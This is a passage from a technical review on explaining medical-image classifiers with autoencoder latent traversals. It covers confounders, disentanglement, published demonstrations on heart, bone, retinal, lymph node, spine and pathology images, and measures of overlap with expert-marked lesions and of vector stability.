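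Stratifying also cannot remove a confounder that nobody recorded. Pairing treated patients with similar untreated ones, as medical statisticians do, has the same limit. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) notes that such pairs agree on the measured confounders but may still differ in unmeasured ones. CheXpert's "Support Devices" label does not distinguish a chest tube from a pacemaker, so groups matched on it can still contain different devices. If hospital staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and the dataset doesn't record this, the look of a portable X-ray stays in v.

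Erogullari and colleagues tried another remedy, pushing the vectors for different concepts toward right angles during fitting. Their loss adds a penalty for overlap to the usual fitting error. If the penalty is too weak, the vectors still overlap, and if it is too strong, they become perpendicular but meaningless. In tests on CelebA and synthetic birds, the vectors became almost perpendicular and still separated images with each concept from those without it nearly as well as before.

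A simpler version of this idea subtracts from v the part that lies along the tube vector. In the example this leaves (0.70, −0.13), which is nearly pure disease, but it works so well only because a and b were perpendicular to begin with. If the disease and the tube both brighten the same part of the chest, their true directions may overlap, and the subtraction would also remove some of the disease. The correction also needs labels for the tube, and anyone who has those can usually stratify instead.

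Correcting for a chest tube may not be desirable, because the tube is a consequence of the pneumothorax. The uncorrected vector shows how patients with the label typically differ from the others, including in their treatment. The stratified vector is closer to showing the collapsed lung alone, but it relies on an odd comparison, because "normal" patients with a chest tube may be recovering from a pneumothorax or having fluid drained. Researchers have to choose which comparison they want, and they can make that choice explicit with a causal model of which variables affect which others.

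### What differs and what a classifier uses

Even without any confounder, v can contain features that a classifier ignores. The earlier formula for the best linear classifier, w = Σ⁻¹v, also holds when the code entries are correlated. Σ is then a covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together as well as how much each one varies. Within each class, let both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let v = (1, 0.8). Then

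Σ⁻¹v = (1 / 0.36) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.8 × 1) = (1, 0)

Suppose the first entry is the width of the heart and the second is the width of the large vessels above it. The vessels are wider in the diseased group, but only by as much as expected from the wider hearts. They add no information once the heart's width is known, so the classifier gives them no weight. A traversal along v still widens both, so a reader could easily conclude that the classifier uses the vessels, although its output would be the same if they had not changed.

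The opposite error is also possible. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so v = (3, 0) and only the first channel differs between the classes. But because the channels are correlated, the best linear classifier gives the second channel, which contains no information about the class, twice as much weight as the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second 0.04, while the weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92.

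To see why, suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so a good classifier needs both. Similarly, a classifier judging whether a lung is hazy on an X-ray might compare the lung's brightness with the shoulder's to correct for the film's exposure. If average exposure is the same in both groups, the shoulder is missing from v, even though changing its brightness would change the classifier's output.

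Haufe and colleagues call the class difference an activation pattern and the classifier's weights an extraction filter. The pattern describes how a signal appears in the data, while the filter describes how to extract it, which includes cancelling interference. They warn that a surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. For a single signal, multiplying the filter by Σ gives the pattern, up to scale, just as Σw gave v in the GdVAE. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because a classifier can give weight to brain sources that contain no relevant signal.

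Following w instead of v gives a better account of this particular classifier, but it does not solve the problem, because it makes less realistic images. In the heart example, a step of length 1 along w = (1, 0) raises the classifier's score as much as a step of α = 1 along v. The step along w widens the heart without changing the vessels, which is rare in real patients. Relative to the natural spread of the codes, it is also 1.67 times as large as the step along v.

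The two directions would agree if, across all the images, the code entries were uncorrelated and had equal variances. The KL term pushes codes toward such a distribution, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found that this usually fails for the mean codes E(x), which are the ones people use. They tested several versions of the autoencoder that discourage correlated entries. As they strengthened the penalty, the entries became less correlated in codes drawn with noise but generally more correlated in the mean codes. The exception was a version that directly penalises correlation between the means.

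Pahde and colleagues applied the distinction to concept activation vectors. They added timestamps to skin photographs, brightened hand X-rays and altered synthetic birds, which gave them pairs of images with and without a known change. They could then compare each vector with the true change in a network's activations. In all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the direction of the true change than the weights of a linear classifier were. The weights were better at detecting whether the change was present, and the paper recommends them for that purpose.

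Better directions also helped them correct one network that had learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. The share of its explanation heatmap that fell on the timestamp dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference of means, but only to 0.54 at best with linear classifiers. In two other networks, the share hardly changed with either method. Their proof that the difference of means withstands noise also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the label. A confounder such as the chest tube violates that assumption, so choosing patterns over filters does not remove it from the direction.

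This theory concerns linear classifiers, and a diagnostic network that takes pixels as input can behave differently. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, trained 50 classifiers on images of handwritten digits and 50 on the images' latent codes, then followed straight paths between digits in the latent space. Predictions changed smoothly for the classifiers trained on codes but abruptly for those trained on images, and some of the latter rose and fell more than once. A linear classifier fitted to the codes is therefore a poor substitute for the classifier under study unless someone has checked that the two respond alike.

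### Findings that vary in place or form

The model at the start of this section assumes that the disease adds the same a to every code. This is roughly true of an enlarged heart, which grows in about the same place in everyone, but not of a lung nodule. If a nodule in position k adds dₖ to the code and a share πₖ of the patients have it there, then

v = π₁d₁ + π₂d₂ + … + π_K d_K

In a code with 100 entries, one for each of 100 positions in the lungs, a nodule might raise only its own position's entry by 1. If all positions are equally likely, every entry of v is 0.01. Adding αv then changes every position equally, so no step size α gives one nodule in one place. At α = 1 it adds 1% of a nodule everywhere, which would look like a very faint haze, and at α = 100 it adds a full nodule at every position.

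Subtracting the difference of averages also fails to remove a nodule. At α = −1, a patient with a nodule in position 37 still has 99% of it, and the other 99 positions have become slightly darker than normal.

This vector has a length of only 0.1. Even with 10,000 images in each group, the random error calculated earlier has a length of 0.14, so the haze would be hard to tell from noise. One could make a separate vector for each position, but then only 100 diseased images would go into each. Each vector would have a length of 1, but its error would also be about 1. Making these vectors would also require knowing where each nodule is, and few of the NIH images have nodule positions marked.

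Opposite changes can cancel completely. When part of a lung collapses, it can pull the heart toward that side. If left-sided and right-sided collapses are equally common and shift the code by d and −d, the heart's movement vanishes from v, although it occurs in every patient. A nonlinear classifier could still use the size of the shift regardless of its direction.

Nicolson and colleagues observed this spreading in concept activation vectors. They used layers of image classifiers that keep a rough map of the picture, so they could see how much of a vector belonged to each region. When the examples of "striped" or "red" varied in position, the weight was spread evenly over the map, and when all the examples were on the left, it was concentrated there. The spread was even only when averaged over many vectors, and single vectors could still favour some regions. They did not decode the vectors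 into images, so the haze itself is a prediction from the algebra. If the prediction is right, difference images should overlap poorly with small marked lesions.

An autoencoder could avoid this problem by recording the presence of a nodule in one entry and its position in others, which the decoder could combine. A single vector could then switch the nodule on or off wherever the patient's position entries placed it. This would help with removing a nodule, but a patient without one has no position to record, so the decoder would have to draw an added nodule in some default place. It also works only if the autoencoder arranges its code this way.

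### Does each entry stand for one medical factor?

Researchers call a code disentangled if each underlying factor, such as heart size or lung volume, affects only one entry. Locatello and colleagues proved that training on images alone cannot guarantee this. Any code with independent entries can be scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new entry depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution of codes unchanged.

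A rotation is the simplest case. Suppose that heart size h and lung volume l are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Define two new entries:

r = (h + l) / √2

s = (h − l) / √2

The variables r and s are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first converts r and s back to h and l produces exactly the same images, with the same probabilities, as one that uses h and l directly. The distribution of images therefore gives no reason to prefer one code over the other, even though raising r enlarges both the heart and the lungs.

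The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because training can favour some arrangements over others. For instance, the encoder adds noise to each entry separately, so rotation can affect the loss, but there is no reason for the favoured arrangement to match medical factors. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple pictures with known factors, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and without labels the researchers could not tell which models had worked well. They did not test medical images, where the true factors are mostly unknown.

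One response is to give the model more information. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work that used labels or known relations between images, and a related field that turned to grouped or time-ordered data. The aim is an identifiable model, meaning that the data determine its factors except for trivial changes such as reordering. Groups can help because a scrambling that is undetectable in one group may be detectable in another. If heart size has a variance of 2 among older patients and lung volume still has a variance of 1, r and s have a covariance of 0.5 in that group, so they are no longer independent. Requiring independent entries within every age group would therefore rule out the rotated code. Two scans of the same patient before and after treatment could provide similar information.

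A mean-difference vector avoids part of the problem because no single entry has to have a meaning. If the disease enlarges only the heart, v is (1, 0) in the first code and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one. The second decoder turns the rotated vector back into a larger heart with unchanged lungs, so the two traversals are identical. Rescaling an entry doesn't change the traversal either. As Pahde and colleagues show, multiplying an entry of the code by 1,000 multiplies the same entry of v by 1,000, and the matching decoder cancels this. The same change divides that entry of a logistic classifier's weight vector w by 1,000, so a traversal along w depends on the arbitrary scale of the code.

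Other kinds of scrambling do affect v. Suppose each code is rotated by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The codes still follow a standard normal distribution, and a decoder adjusted to undo the rotation generates the same images as before. But a straight line in the original latent space becomes a curve in the new one, and the average of the rotated codes is generally not the same as the original average after rotation. The two models can therefore produce different traversals from the same patient and the same labels, even though they model the images equally well.

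Labels also do not separate factors that occur together. If diseased patients more often have a chest tube, the direction in which the groups differ includes the tube, even in a perfectly disentangled code. In such a code, though, the tube's component would be easy to find and set to zero. To test for the arbitrary curvature, one can train the autoencoder several times with different random seeds and compare the decoded traversals for the same patient. The vectors can't be compared directly, since each run may arrange its latent space differently.

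## Demonstrations on patient data

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from demonstrations in which researchers move an image's latent code from health toward disease, or back, and check whether the decoded image changes as a doctor would expect. Some judge the change by eye, and others measure it, for example by calculating heart muscle mass. None of the studies below had an independent record of which features the model used.

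### A healthy heart moved toward disease

Biffi, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Interpretable Anatomical Features Through Deep Generative Models*, studied hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle. They used MRI scans of 686 patients and 679 healthy volunteers from several centres. Software outlined the muscle of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and the autoencoder received only the resulting 3D shapes, one of the relaxed heart and one of the contracted heart for each person. The shapes contain no brightness information, so differences between scanners could affect the results only by changing the outlines.

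The encoder compressed each pair of shapes into a code of 64 numbers. Biffi and colleagues attached a small classifier to this code and trained all the networks together, adding the classification error to the reconstruction error and the KL term. Training therefore favoured codes that separated patients from volunteers and also let the decoder rebuild the heart.

For the traversal, they picked one healthy heart at random from the training set and repeatedly updated its code:

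μ ← μ + 0.1 ∂y/∂μ

Here y is the classifier's output for the disease. Latent Shift computes its gradient once, but this method recomputes it at every step, so the path can bend. The gradient doesn't pass through the decoder, because the classifier takes the code as its input. If the classifier relied on some part of the code that the decoder ignored, following the path would change that part without changing the decoded heart.

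The decoded hearts gained muscle mass, their cavities shrank, and the septum, the wall between the two ventricles, thickened more than the rest. This is the typical pattern of the disease. Biffi and colleagues measured the mass by counting muscle voxels (3D pixels) and the cavity by fitting a labelled template to each shape. At the eighth step, where the classifier's output favored neither group, the heart looked normal when relaxed but thickened when contracted. They suggested that a change in how the heart contracts might also help tell the groups apart.

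The classifier correctly labelled all 200 people in the internal test set and 36 of 40 in a public dataset. The second result is compatible with an error rate from about 3% to 24%. Three of the four errors involved shapes that did not cover the whole ventricle. The latent code separates the two groups well, but the groups differed in more than the disease.

The patients' average age was 57 and 27% were women, while the volunteers' average age was 40.6 and 55% were women. By the formula for confounders, a difference of averages from this cohort would include 16 years of ageing and 28% of the difference between a male and a female heart. The direction came from a classifier instead, but the classifier could use the same differences. Men usually have heavier left ventricles than women, and the alignment step corrected the hearts' position and orientation but not their size. The cavity also tends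 to shrink with age. Making a heart older and more male could therefore produce milder versions of two of the three changes. The uneven thickening of the septum is harder to explain this way, although a bulge at the top of the septum becomes more common in old age.

The disease probably accounts for most of what the decoded hearts show, since thick muscle defines it, but the demonstration doesn't measure how much. It would help to compare patients only with volunteers of the same age and sex, and to run the same procedure on older and younger volunteers to see how much of the pattern appears without disease.

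The rising probabilities shown with the decoded hearts add little information, because the classifier computed them from the shifted latent codes, not from re-encoding the decoded hearts.

Biffi, Cerrolaza and colleagues (2020), some of whom had worked on the earlier model, point out in *Explainable Anatomical Shape Analysis through Deep Hierarchical Generative Models* that its latent space mixed the disease with every other variation in shape, and that each path applied to one person and had no obvious stopping point. They also report that 436 patients and 451 volunteers remained after quality control, which excluded about a third of the cohort.

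Their new autoencoder had three levels of code, with 64, 32 and 2 numbers, and the classifier used only the level with two. They generated 1,000 shapes from each class, averaged them and compared wall thickness point by point. The septum again differed most. This result describes the groups instead of one heart, but averaging more shapes does not remove the effect of any difference in age or sex between the groups. The codes on the other two levels also clustered by class, so information about the disease was not confined to the two numbers the classifier used.

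### Differences between classes, without a claim about the classifier

Zou, Faisan and colleagues also worked with shapes in *Disentangled representations*, but their task was to tell men from women by the hip bone. Sex makes a good test, though it is not a disease, because anatomists already know how male and female hip bones differ. The data came from CT scans of 470 men and 282 women, whose average ages were 65.8 and 65.6, so age is unlikely to explain what the model found.

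The latent code used by Zou and colleagues has two parts, a label y for sex and 16 other numbers z. The encoder takes the label into account when it computes z. They explain why with the example of height. A woman 160 cm tall is about average, while a man of that height is short, so a measure of size that is independent of sex should be higher for the woman. To turn a male bone into a female one, the program keeps z, switches y and decodes, without adding a vector or needing a step size.

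The female versions had a wider angle below the pubic bones, and the large opening in the hip bone changed from an oval to a triangle, as anatomists would expect. A separately trained classifier assigned more than 99% of the switched bones to the opposite sex. That rate is high partly because the researchers chose the model's settings to maximise it on validation data.

Zou and colleagues also looked at the iliac crest, the upper rim of the bone, which differs little between the sexes and so should not change. The autoencoder reconstructed it badly, so comparing a sex-switched bone with the original would have shown a large difference there. When they compared the male and female reconstructions with each other, the difference at the crest was small relative to the reconstruction error, though it did not disappear.

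Their stated aim is to "reveal class differences", not to show what a neural network has learned. This is the more modest claim because anyone can check it without a classifier, by measuring the angle in real men and women. A claim about a classifier has to be true of that particular network, and a bone switched from one sex to the other would look the same whether the network used the angle or the width of the pelvic inlet.

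The paper partly departs from this aim by also using the male and female versions to examine six bones that one or other of two classifiers got wrong. For three of them, the original looked more like the version of the correct sex, which would give a user good reason to doubt the classifier. Zou and colleagues then suggest that the badly reconstructed iliac crest may have caused these errors. Testing this claim about the classifier would mean correcting the crest and classifying the bone again.

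### Moving one entry of the code at a time

Some researchers do without a disease direction. They change a single entry of the code, decode the result and try to name what changed.

The approach worked fairly well for electrocardiograms. The FactorECG is a 32-entry code from a variational autoencoder trained on 1.1 million recordings. Only 21 of the entries carried useful information. One had a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate, but the best matches for three other standard measurements had correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.6. Fairly simple statistical models made diagnoses from the entries, so the traversals show the actual inputs to the diagnosis. The drawback is that the diagnosis can't use any information missing from the code. The autoencoder did not always reproduce the height of the main spike in the heartbeat, and the developers think this is why the system was worse than an ordinary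 network at detecting an enlarged left ventricle.

The results for eye images were less clear. In *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, Julian, Dou and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on retinal photographs and another on cross-sectional scans, both from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each autoencoder encoded an image as 256 numbers. Instead of using a KL term, they trained a separate network to distinguish these codes from samples of a standard normal distribution, and trained the encoder to produce codes that the network could not distinguish from them.

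The first version for photographs reproduced the blood vessels poorly. Vessels cover only about 4% of the pixels, so leaving them out added little to the training loss. The researchers gave vessel pixels about 12 times the weight of other pixels and added a loss that used another network to compare features of the original and reconstructed images. The reconstructions still lacked the smallest vessels.

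For each entry, they took a real image whose value for that entry was near average and moved the value four standard deviations in both directions, keeping the other entries fixed. In a normal distribution, only about one image in 16,000 lies that far from the mean, so the decoder had seen few examples of such codes. Even with steps this large, many traversals gave only diffuse changes in brightness that were "challenging to interpret biologically and clinically". The paper shows only the traversals that people could interpret.

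One entry that the researchers could not tie to a clear part of the retina still had 239 statistically significant correlations with brain measurements and cognitive traits, among the most of any entry. The individual correlations in this analysis were weak, and none was stronger than about 0.23 except those based on small samples. Other entries that correlated with disease seemed to encode pigmentation or the effect of a cataract on the image, and Julian and colleagues warn that these may reflect ancestry, social background or age.

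Published traversals can therefore make a code look better than it is. A reader who sees 20 clear examples cannot tell whether the researchers chose them from 25 entries or from 512. There is also no reason for a disease to correspond to a single entry, as the rotated code example showed.

### Lymph nodes and a partly circular direction

Keel, Quyn and colleagues used a mean-difference vector on lung lesions in 2023. In *Radiological staging clinical decision support model for rectal cancer lymph node metastasis* (2026), they applied the same arithmetic to MRI scans of 458 patients with rectal cancer. They wanted to find out whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Their variational autoencoder encoded a small patch around each node as 432 numbers.

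Keel and colleagues did not have labels for individual nodes. A pathologist can say after surgery whether a patient had cancerous nodes, but researchers can rarely match those nodes to the ones on an old scan, so they sorted the nodes with the help of a classifier. The "malignant" group contained nodes with a predicted probability of malignancy of at least 0.66, from patients with cancer in their nodes. The "benign" group contained nodes with a probability of at most 0.33, from patients without it. The vector runs from the average code of the benign group to that of the malignant group, and they added it in steps of 0.5.

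In the paper's two examples, the node grows, its border becomes more irregular and its signal more uneven, while the surrounding tissue stays the same. The predicted probability appears beside each step. The researchers conclude that the direction matches what the classifier labels malignant.

This agreement partly comes from how the vector was made. Unlike an ordinary mean-difference vector, this one averages nodes chosen by the classifier's scores, so moving toward the high-scoring nodes should raise the score. The three visible changes are not very surprising either, because the classifier received the image code along with direct measurements of each node's size, border and texture, which radiologists also look for. High-scoring nodes would tend to be large, irregular and uneven even if the classifier had learned nothing from the image code.

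The examples show that the autoencoder can draw these signs, which is not easy because the average node was 5.5 mm across its short axis, or about ten pixels, and often appeared on only one or two slices. The claim that the background stayed fixed is based on two patches from a dataset of 3,760 nodes.

### What changed with diffusion decoders

Blurred images limit what can be seen in a traversal. Since about 2022, some researchers have replaced the decoder with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from an image gradually. In a diffusion autoencoder, the encoder's code guides the removal of noise. Running this process in reverse on the original image gives a noise pattern that holds the details missing from the code. The model can then use the code and the pattern to rebuild the image almost exactly.

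To make a counterfactual image, researchers move the code along the disease direction and reuse the noise pattern. Reusing the noise pattern keeps much of the fine detail of the patient's image, but it may also keep any signs of disease in that pattern.

Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, trained a diffusion autoencoder on 12,019 CT slices of the spine, each centred on one vertebra. They wanted to show compression fractures, in which a vertebra partly collapses. They moved codes along a concept activation vector rather than a difference of means. They also fitted a line relating a code's distance from the linear classifier's boundary to the fracture's clinical grade, from 0 to 3, so that a user could ask for a particular grade.

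The diffusion autoencoder's images were sharp, and the best examples showed a healthy vertebra collapsing step by step. When the researchers encoded and rebuilt images of fractured vertebrae, the diffusion autoencoder kept the fracture cavity, while a GAN lost most of it. They did not compare the diffusion autoencoder's images with those of a variational autoencoder, so the results are only indirect evidence that a diffusion decoder fixes the variational autoencoder's blur.

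The failures are more informative. When Atad and colleagues moved images of two vertebrae further in the healthy direction, a lung appeared beside them. Fractures are more common in the lower back, and the lungs lie next to the upper part of the spine, so the healthy direction had also come to represent a higher position in the spine. This confounder was easy to recognise because the decoder drew the lung clearly. A blurrier decoder might have produced only a dark patch.

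In another example, the vertebra in the centre stayed the same while the one above it collapsed. The slices include neighbouring vertebrae, and the direction had not separated them from the labelled one.

The researchers also tried the method on other diseases and asked a clinician to look at the results:

- An image that was supposed to show the worst grade of spinal disc degeneration, grade V, had only a slight loss of signal and hardly any loss of height. It looked more like grade II.
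- In photographs of eyes with diabetic damage, moving toward health added blur.
- In one brain scan, the step removed only part of the fluid around a tumour.
- Some brains changed size, perhaps because slices with and without fluid tended to come from different heights in the head.

Atad and colleagues regard such mistakes as a strength because they expose a model's biases. This is fair as long as the biases are attributed to the right model. The lung example shows that a linear classifier trained on these codes had learned the position of the vertebra, but the conventional diagnostic network they trained for comparison may not have learned the same thing.

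The classifier has a more direct role in MoPaDi, a system for microscope images of tumours presented in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). MoPaDi is built around a diffusion autoencoder. Its classifiers take the autoencoder's codes as input, and the direction comes from a classifier's weights or its gradient. In the main test, on bowel cancer, a classifier predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that pathologists can partly recognise from the tissue. The classifier was mediocre. Given one tumour with the feature and one without, it would rank the one with the feature higher about 73% of the time, and 67% in a separate group of patients.

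Three pathologists compared the first and last images of 52 traversals and ticked the features they saw in each. As the images moved toward instability, the glands broke down, the cells grew in solid sheets and mucus increased, all known signs of instability. But the pathologists chose from a prepared list of relevant features, which made it hard to report anything unexpected. The published percentages also count a feature as present if even one of the three ticked it.

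In a separate test, three pathologists and a trainee looked at 150 real and 150 synthetic images and mistook 41.7% of the synthetic ones for real. They were better at recognising real images, so they must have identified more than 58% of those correctly and could still tell the two kinds apart to some extent. Even a perfect score for realism would show only that the decoder produces believable tissue, not that it made the right change.

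Many of the altered images also changed colour, because hospitals stain their slides differently. This could mean that the classifier was using the stain as a shortcut. To test this, Žigutytė and colleagues ran the classifier on hybrids that combined the structure of the original image with the colours of the altered one, and the reverse. Moving toward instability raised the classifier's log-odds by a median of 8.9. Structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and stain for 1.1. They acknowledge that the hybrids don't separate colour from structure perfectly, but this test is much better evidence than looking at the images, because it measures how the classifier responds when mainly colour or mainly structure changes.

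Three other classifiers, built on different image encoders, also gave the altered images higher scores. This makes it less likely that the changes were a quirk of MoPaDi. But a change that very different classifiers all respond to probably reflects a general difference between the classes, so it is weaker evidence of what the original classifier relies on.

The classifier's prediction could also change before the tissue looked right. In lung cancer, 98.8% of the altered images switched class at one step size, yet some images meant to show adenocarcinoma still had clear features of squamous cell carcinoma, their original type. In breast cancer, about 97% switched at the largest step size, but images moved from the lobular to the ductal type still had more connective tissue and fewer epithelial cells than real ductal tumours. The high percentages mean little because the researchers had increased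 the step sizes until most images switched.

Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the lung classifier may rely more on other features. The remaining squamous features could also come from the noise pattern, which the edit does not change. Decoding the same shifted code with a new noise pattern would help distinguish these explanations. If the squamous features then disappeared, the original noise pattern had probably preserved them.

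### How much a convincing example can establish

A successful demonstration shows that the direction encodes something a doctor can recognise, such as the thickening of the septum or the collapse of the vertebra. These changes would not have appeared if the code contained no information about the disease.

It is much harder to show that nothing else changed. Viewers tend to watch the vertebra, and the change in the lung became obvious only after the researchers had moved the code further than necessary. The number of examples also matters. A method that works on one randomly chosen patient could still fail on up to 95% of patients, by the usual statistical standard. Ten successes in ten randomly chosen patients would lower that limit to 26%, but successes that the researchers picked by hand don't limit the failure rate.

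The classifier may not depend on the features that change, even when the images are convincing. In the heart study, the muscle mass, the cavity and the septum changed together as the predicted probability rose. A classifier that used only the size of the cavity could have produced the same rise, and so could one that had learned to recognise older men. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to change one feature at a time and run the classifier on each resulting image.

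## Agreement with marked lesions and stability across datasets

Radiologists have drawn boxes around the findings in some chest X-rays, and checking against these boxes is more objective than judging example images by eye. If a step toward a disease changes the pixels inside the box, it at least affects the right part of the body. Researchers can also recompute the disease vector from other images and see whether it points the same way. Maksudov and colleagues did both, and theirs is the closest published measurement of a fixed disease vector. However, they used a concept activation vector rather than a difference of means, and a plain autoencoder without the KL term.

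### Overlap between changed pixels and expert boxes

Maksudov and colleagues made each vector from 250 X-rays with a finding and 250 without. They then moved the codes of NIH images along the vector and mapped the pixels that changed. To compare a map with a radiologist's box, they used Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which keeps as many of the most changed pixels as the box contains. Because the kept pixels and the box have equal areas, an IoU of 0.33 means that half of the kept pixels lie inside the box.

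They tested single vectors, an average of several vectors, and Latent Shift, which follows a classifier's gradient:

| Finding | Single NIH vectors | Averaged NIH vector | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.260 | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Effusion | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Mass | 0.039 | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Nodule | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

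Maksudov and colleagues conclude that their method does not beat Latent Shift, but their averaged vector did beat it for the enlarged heart. About 53% of the averaged vector's highlighted pixels were inside the box, compared with 44% for Latent Shift. The single vectors did slightly worse than Latent Shift. Latent Shift might have nearly closed the gap with a different classifier, since its average IoU on enlarged hearts was 0.21, 0.33 and 0.35 with the three classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested.

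The other scores are very low. The NIH boxes cover about 8% of the image, according to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026). If a map highlighted 8% of the pixels at random, about 8% of those would fall inside the box, for an IoU of 0.04. The vector's scores for effusion and atelectasis are close to 0.04, though this is only a rough comparison because box sizes differ between findings.

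Maksudov and colleagues suggest two reasons. The autoencoder may not reproduce small features well enough. Small findings also occur in different parts of the lung, while the heart is always in about the same place. The second reason fits the spreading that Nicolson and colleagues observed in concept vectors.

The results for Latent Shift help separate these explanations. Latent Shift also needs the decoder to draw the finding, so if both methods used the same autoencoder, poor reconstruction cannot explain why Latent Shift scored nearly three times as high as the fixed vector for effusion. Latent Shift computes a new direction for each patient, which a fixed vector cannot do. Effusions are often large and can be on either side of the chest, so varied position is the more likely problem there. For nodules, both methods scored close to zero, as expected if the decoder could not draw them.

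The enlarged heart is also the easiest finding to locate without looking at the image. Qiu took the boxes produced by a common heatmap method and changed their positions but not their sizes. For the enlarged heart, a box at a fixed position always had at least a tenth of its area inside the radiologist's box. That is a loose criterion, and an average IoU of 0.36 is much harder to reach, so a fixed map would not necessarily match the vector's score.

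Maksudov and colleagues did not include a control of this kind. A simple one would compare each patient's map with another patient's box. If the IoU hardly fell, most of the overlap would come from the heart's usual position rather than anything specific to the patient.

### Whether vectors from different images agree

To measure stability, Maksudov and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between vectors for atelectasis. It averaged 0.27 between NIH vectors, 0.22 between CheXpert vectors and 0.10 between vectors from different datasets. Similarities between random vectors and the disease vectors were close to 0, with a spread of about 0.03. The researchers consider even 0.10 very high for a space with so many dimensions. That similarity is too high to be chance, but any feature that differs between the groups in both datasets, including a confounder, could produce it.

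The averages within each dataset are probably too high, because they seem to include the similarity of each vector with itself, which is always 1. The spread is the first clue. It is 0.24 for the NIH vectors but only 0.08 for comparisons between datasets. If one compares ten vectors with each other in a 10 × 10 table, 10 of the 100 entries are self-comparisons. Let c be the average of the other 90. For NIH,

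0.1 × 1 + 0.9c = 0.265, so c = 0.18

The self-comparisons alone would then give a spread of 0.3 × (1 − 0.18), or about 0.25, which is almost exactly the reported value. The same calculation for CheXpert gives c = 0.13 and a spread of 0.26, which also matches. Eleven vectors would fit as well, with slightly higher values of c (0.19 and 0.14).

A second check supports this. For vectors of length 1, the square of their average similarity to their mean equals the average of the whole table, including self-comparisons. The reported similarities to the mean are 0.515 for NIH and 0.467 for CheXpert. Their squares, 0.265 and 0.218, match the reported averages to three decimal places.

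Maksudov and colleagues then compared averaged vectors and found much higher similarities, 0.97 within each dataset. These averages probably share most of their images. Two averages of ten vectors each would have an expected similarity of only 0.69 for NIH and 0.60 for CheXpert if every vector came from separate images, but about 0.97 and 0.96 if they shared nine of their ten vectors. The paper is unclear about the overlap, since the text mentions four sets of vectors and the list of settings gives ten vectors per average. Sharing would be hard to avoid for an enlarged heart, because only 2,776 NIH images have that label, according to the paper, and ten batches of 250 use 2,500 of them. A similarity of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that a new group of patients would give the same direction.

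The averaged vectors from NIH and CheXpert had a similarity of 0.41. Shared images cannot explain this, because the two collections come from different hospitals. It is higher than 0.10 mainly because averaging removes noise. One can estimate how similar the two directions would be without any noise by dividing the similarity between datasets by the geometric mean of the corrected similarities within them:

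0.101 / √(0.183 × 0.131) = 0.65

This assumes that the batches within each dataset shared no images. If they did, the true figure would be higher. A similarity of 0.65 is an angle of about 49 degrees, so the two directions are similar but far from identical. The remaining difference could come from the hospitals' patients and equipment, or from the software that labelled the reports.

Overlap also fell when the vector came from the other dataset. On the NIH boxes for enlarged hearts, the averaged CheXpert vector scored 0.22, compared with 0.36 for the averaged NIH vector.

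### How much disagreement comes from sampling noise

Noise in the estimated vectors can make similarity low even if the disease looks the same in each batch. Suppose that the vector is estimated as a difference of means, that the true vector v has length s, and that each of the d entries of the code varies independently within a group with a variance of 1. Averaging n images per group leaves a variance of 1/n in each entry. Subtracting one group's average from the other's doubles this to 2/n, so the error in the estimated vector has an expected squared length of 2d/n.

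Two estimates from separate images have independent errors, which cancel on average in their dot product. The expected dot product is therefore s². The errors still make each estimate longer, with an expected squared length of s² + 2d/n. The expected cosine similarity is about

s² / (s² + 2d/n)

With d = 1000, n = 250 and s² = 2, this is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2. Two research groups could study the same disease with the same autoencoder and random samples of the same patients, and still get nearly perpendicular vectors. Each vector would have a similarity of √0.2, or about 0.45, with the true one.

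The expected similarity rises to 0.71 with 2,500 images in each group and to 0.91 with 10,000. Adding only normal images, which are usually easier to find, helps much less. With 250 diseased images and unlimited normal ones, the noise term falls from 8 to 4, and the similarity rises only to 0.33.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied this noise for several kinds of concept vector, including the difference of means. They resampled the comparison examples but kept the concept examples fixed, so their results leave out the noise from a small group of diseased patients. They proved that the variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, and confirmed this in experiments with images, tables and text. In their test on tabular data, the difference of means had the lowest variance for a given amount of computing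 time, mostly because averaging is much faster than training a classifier.

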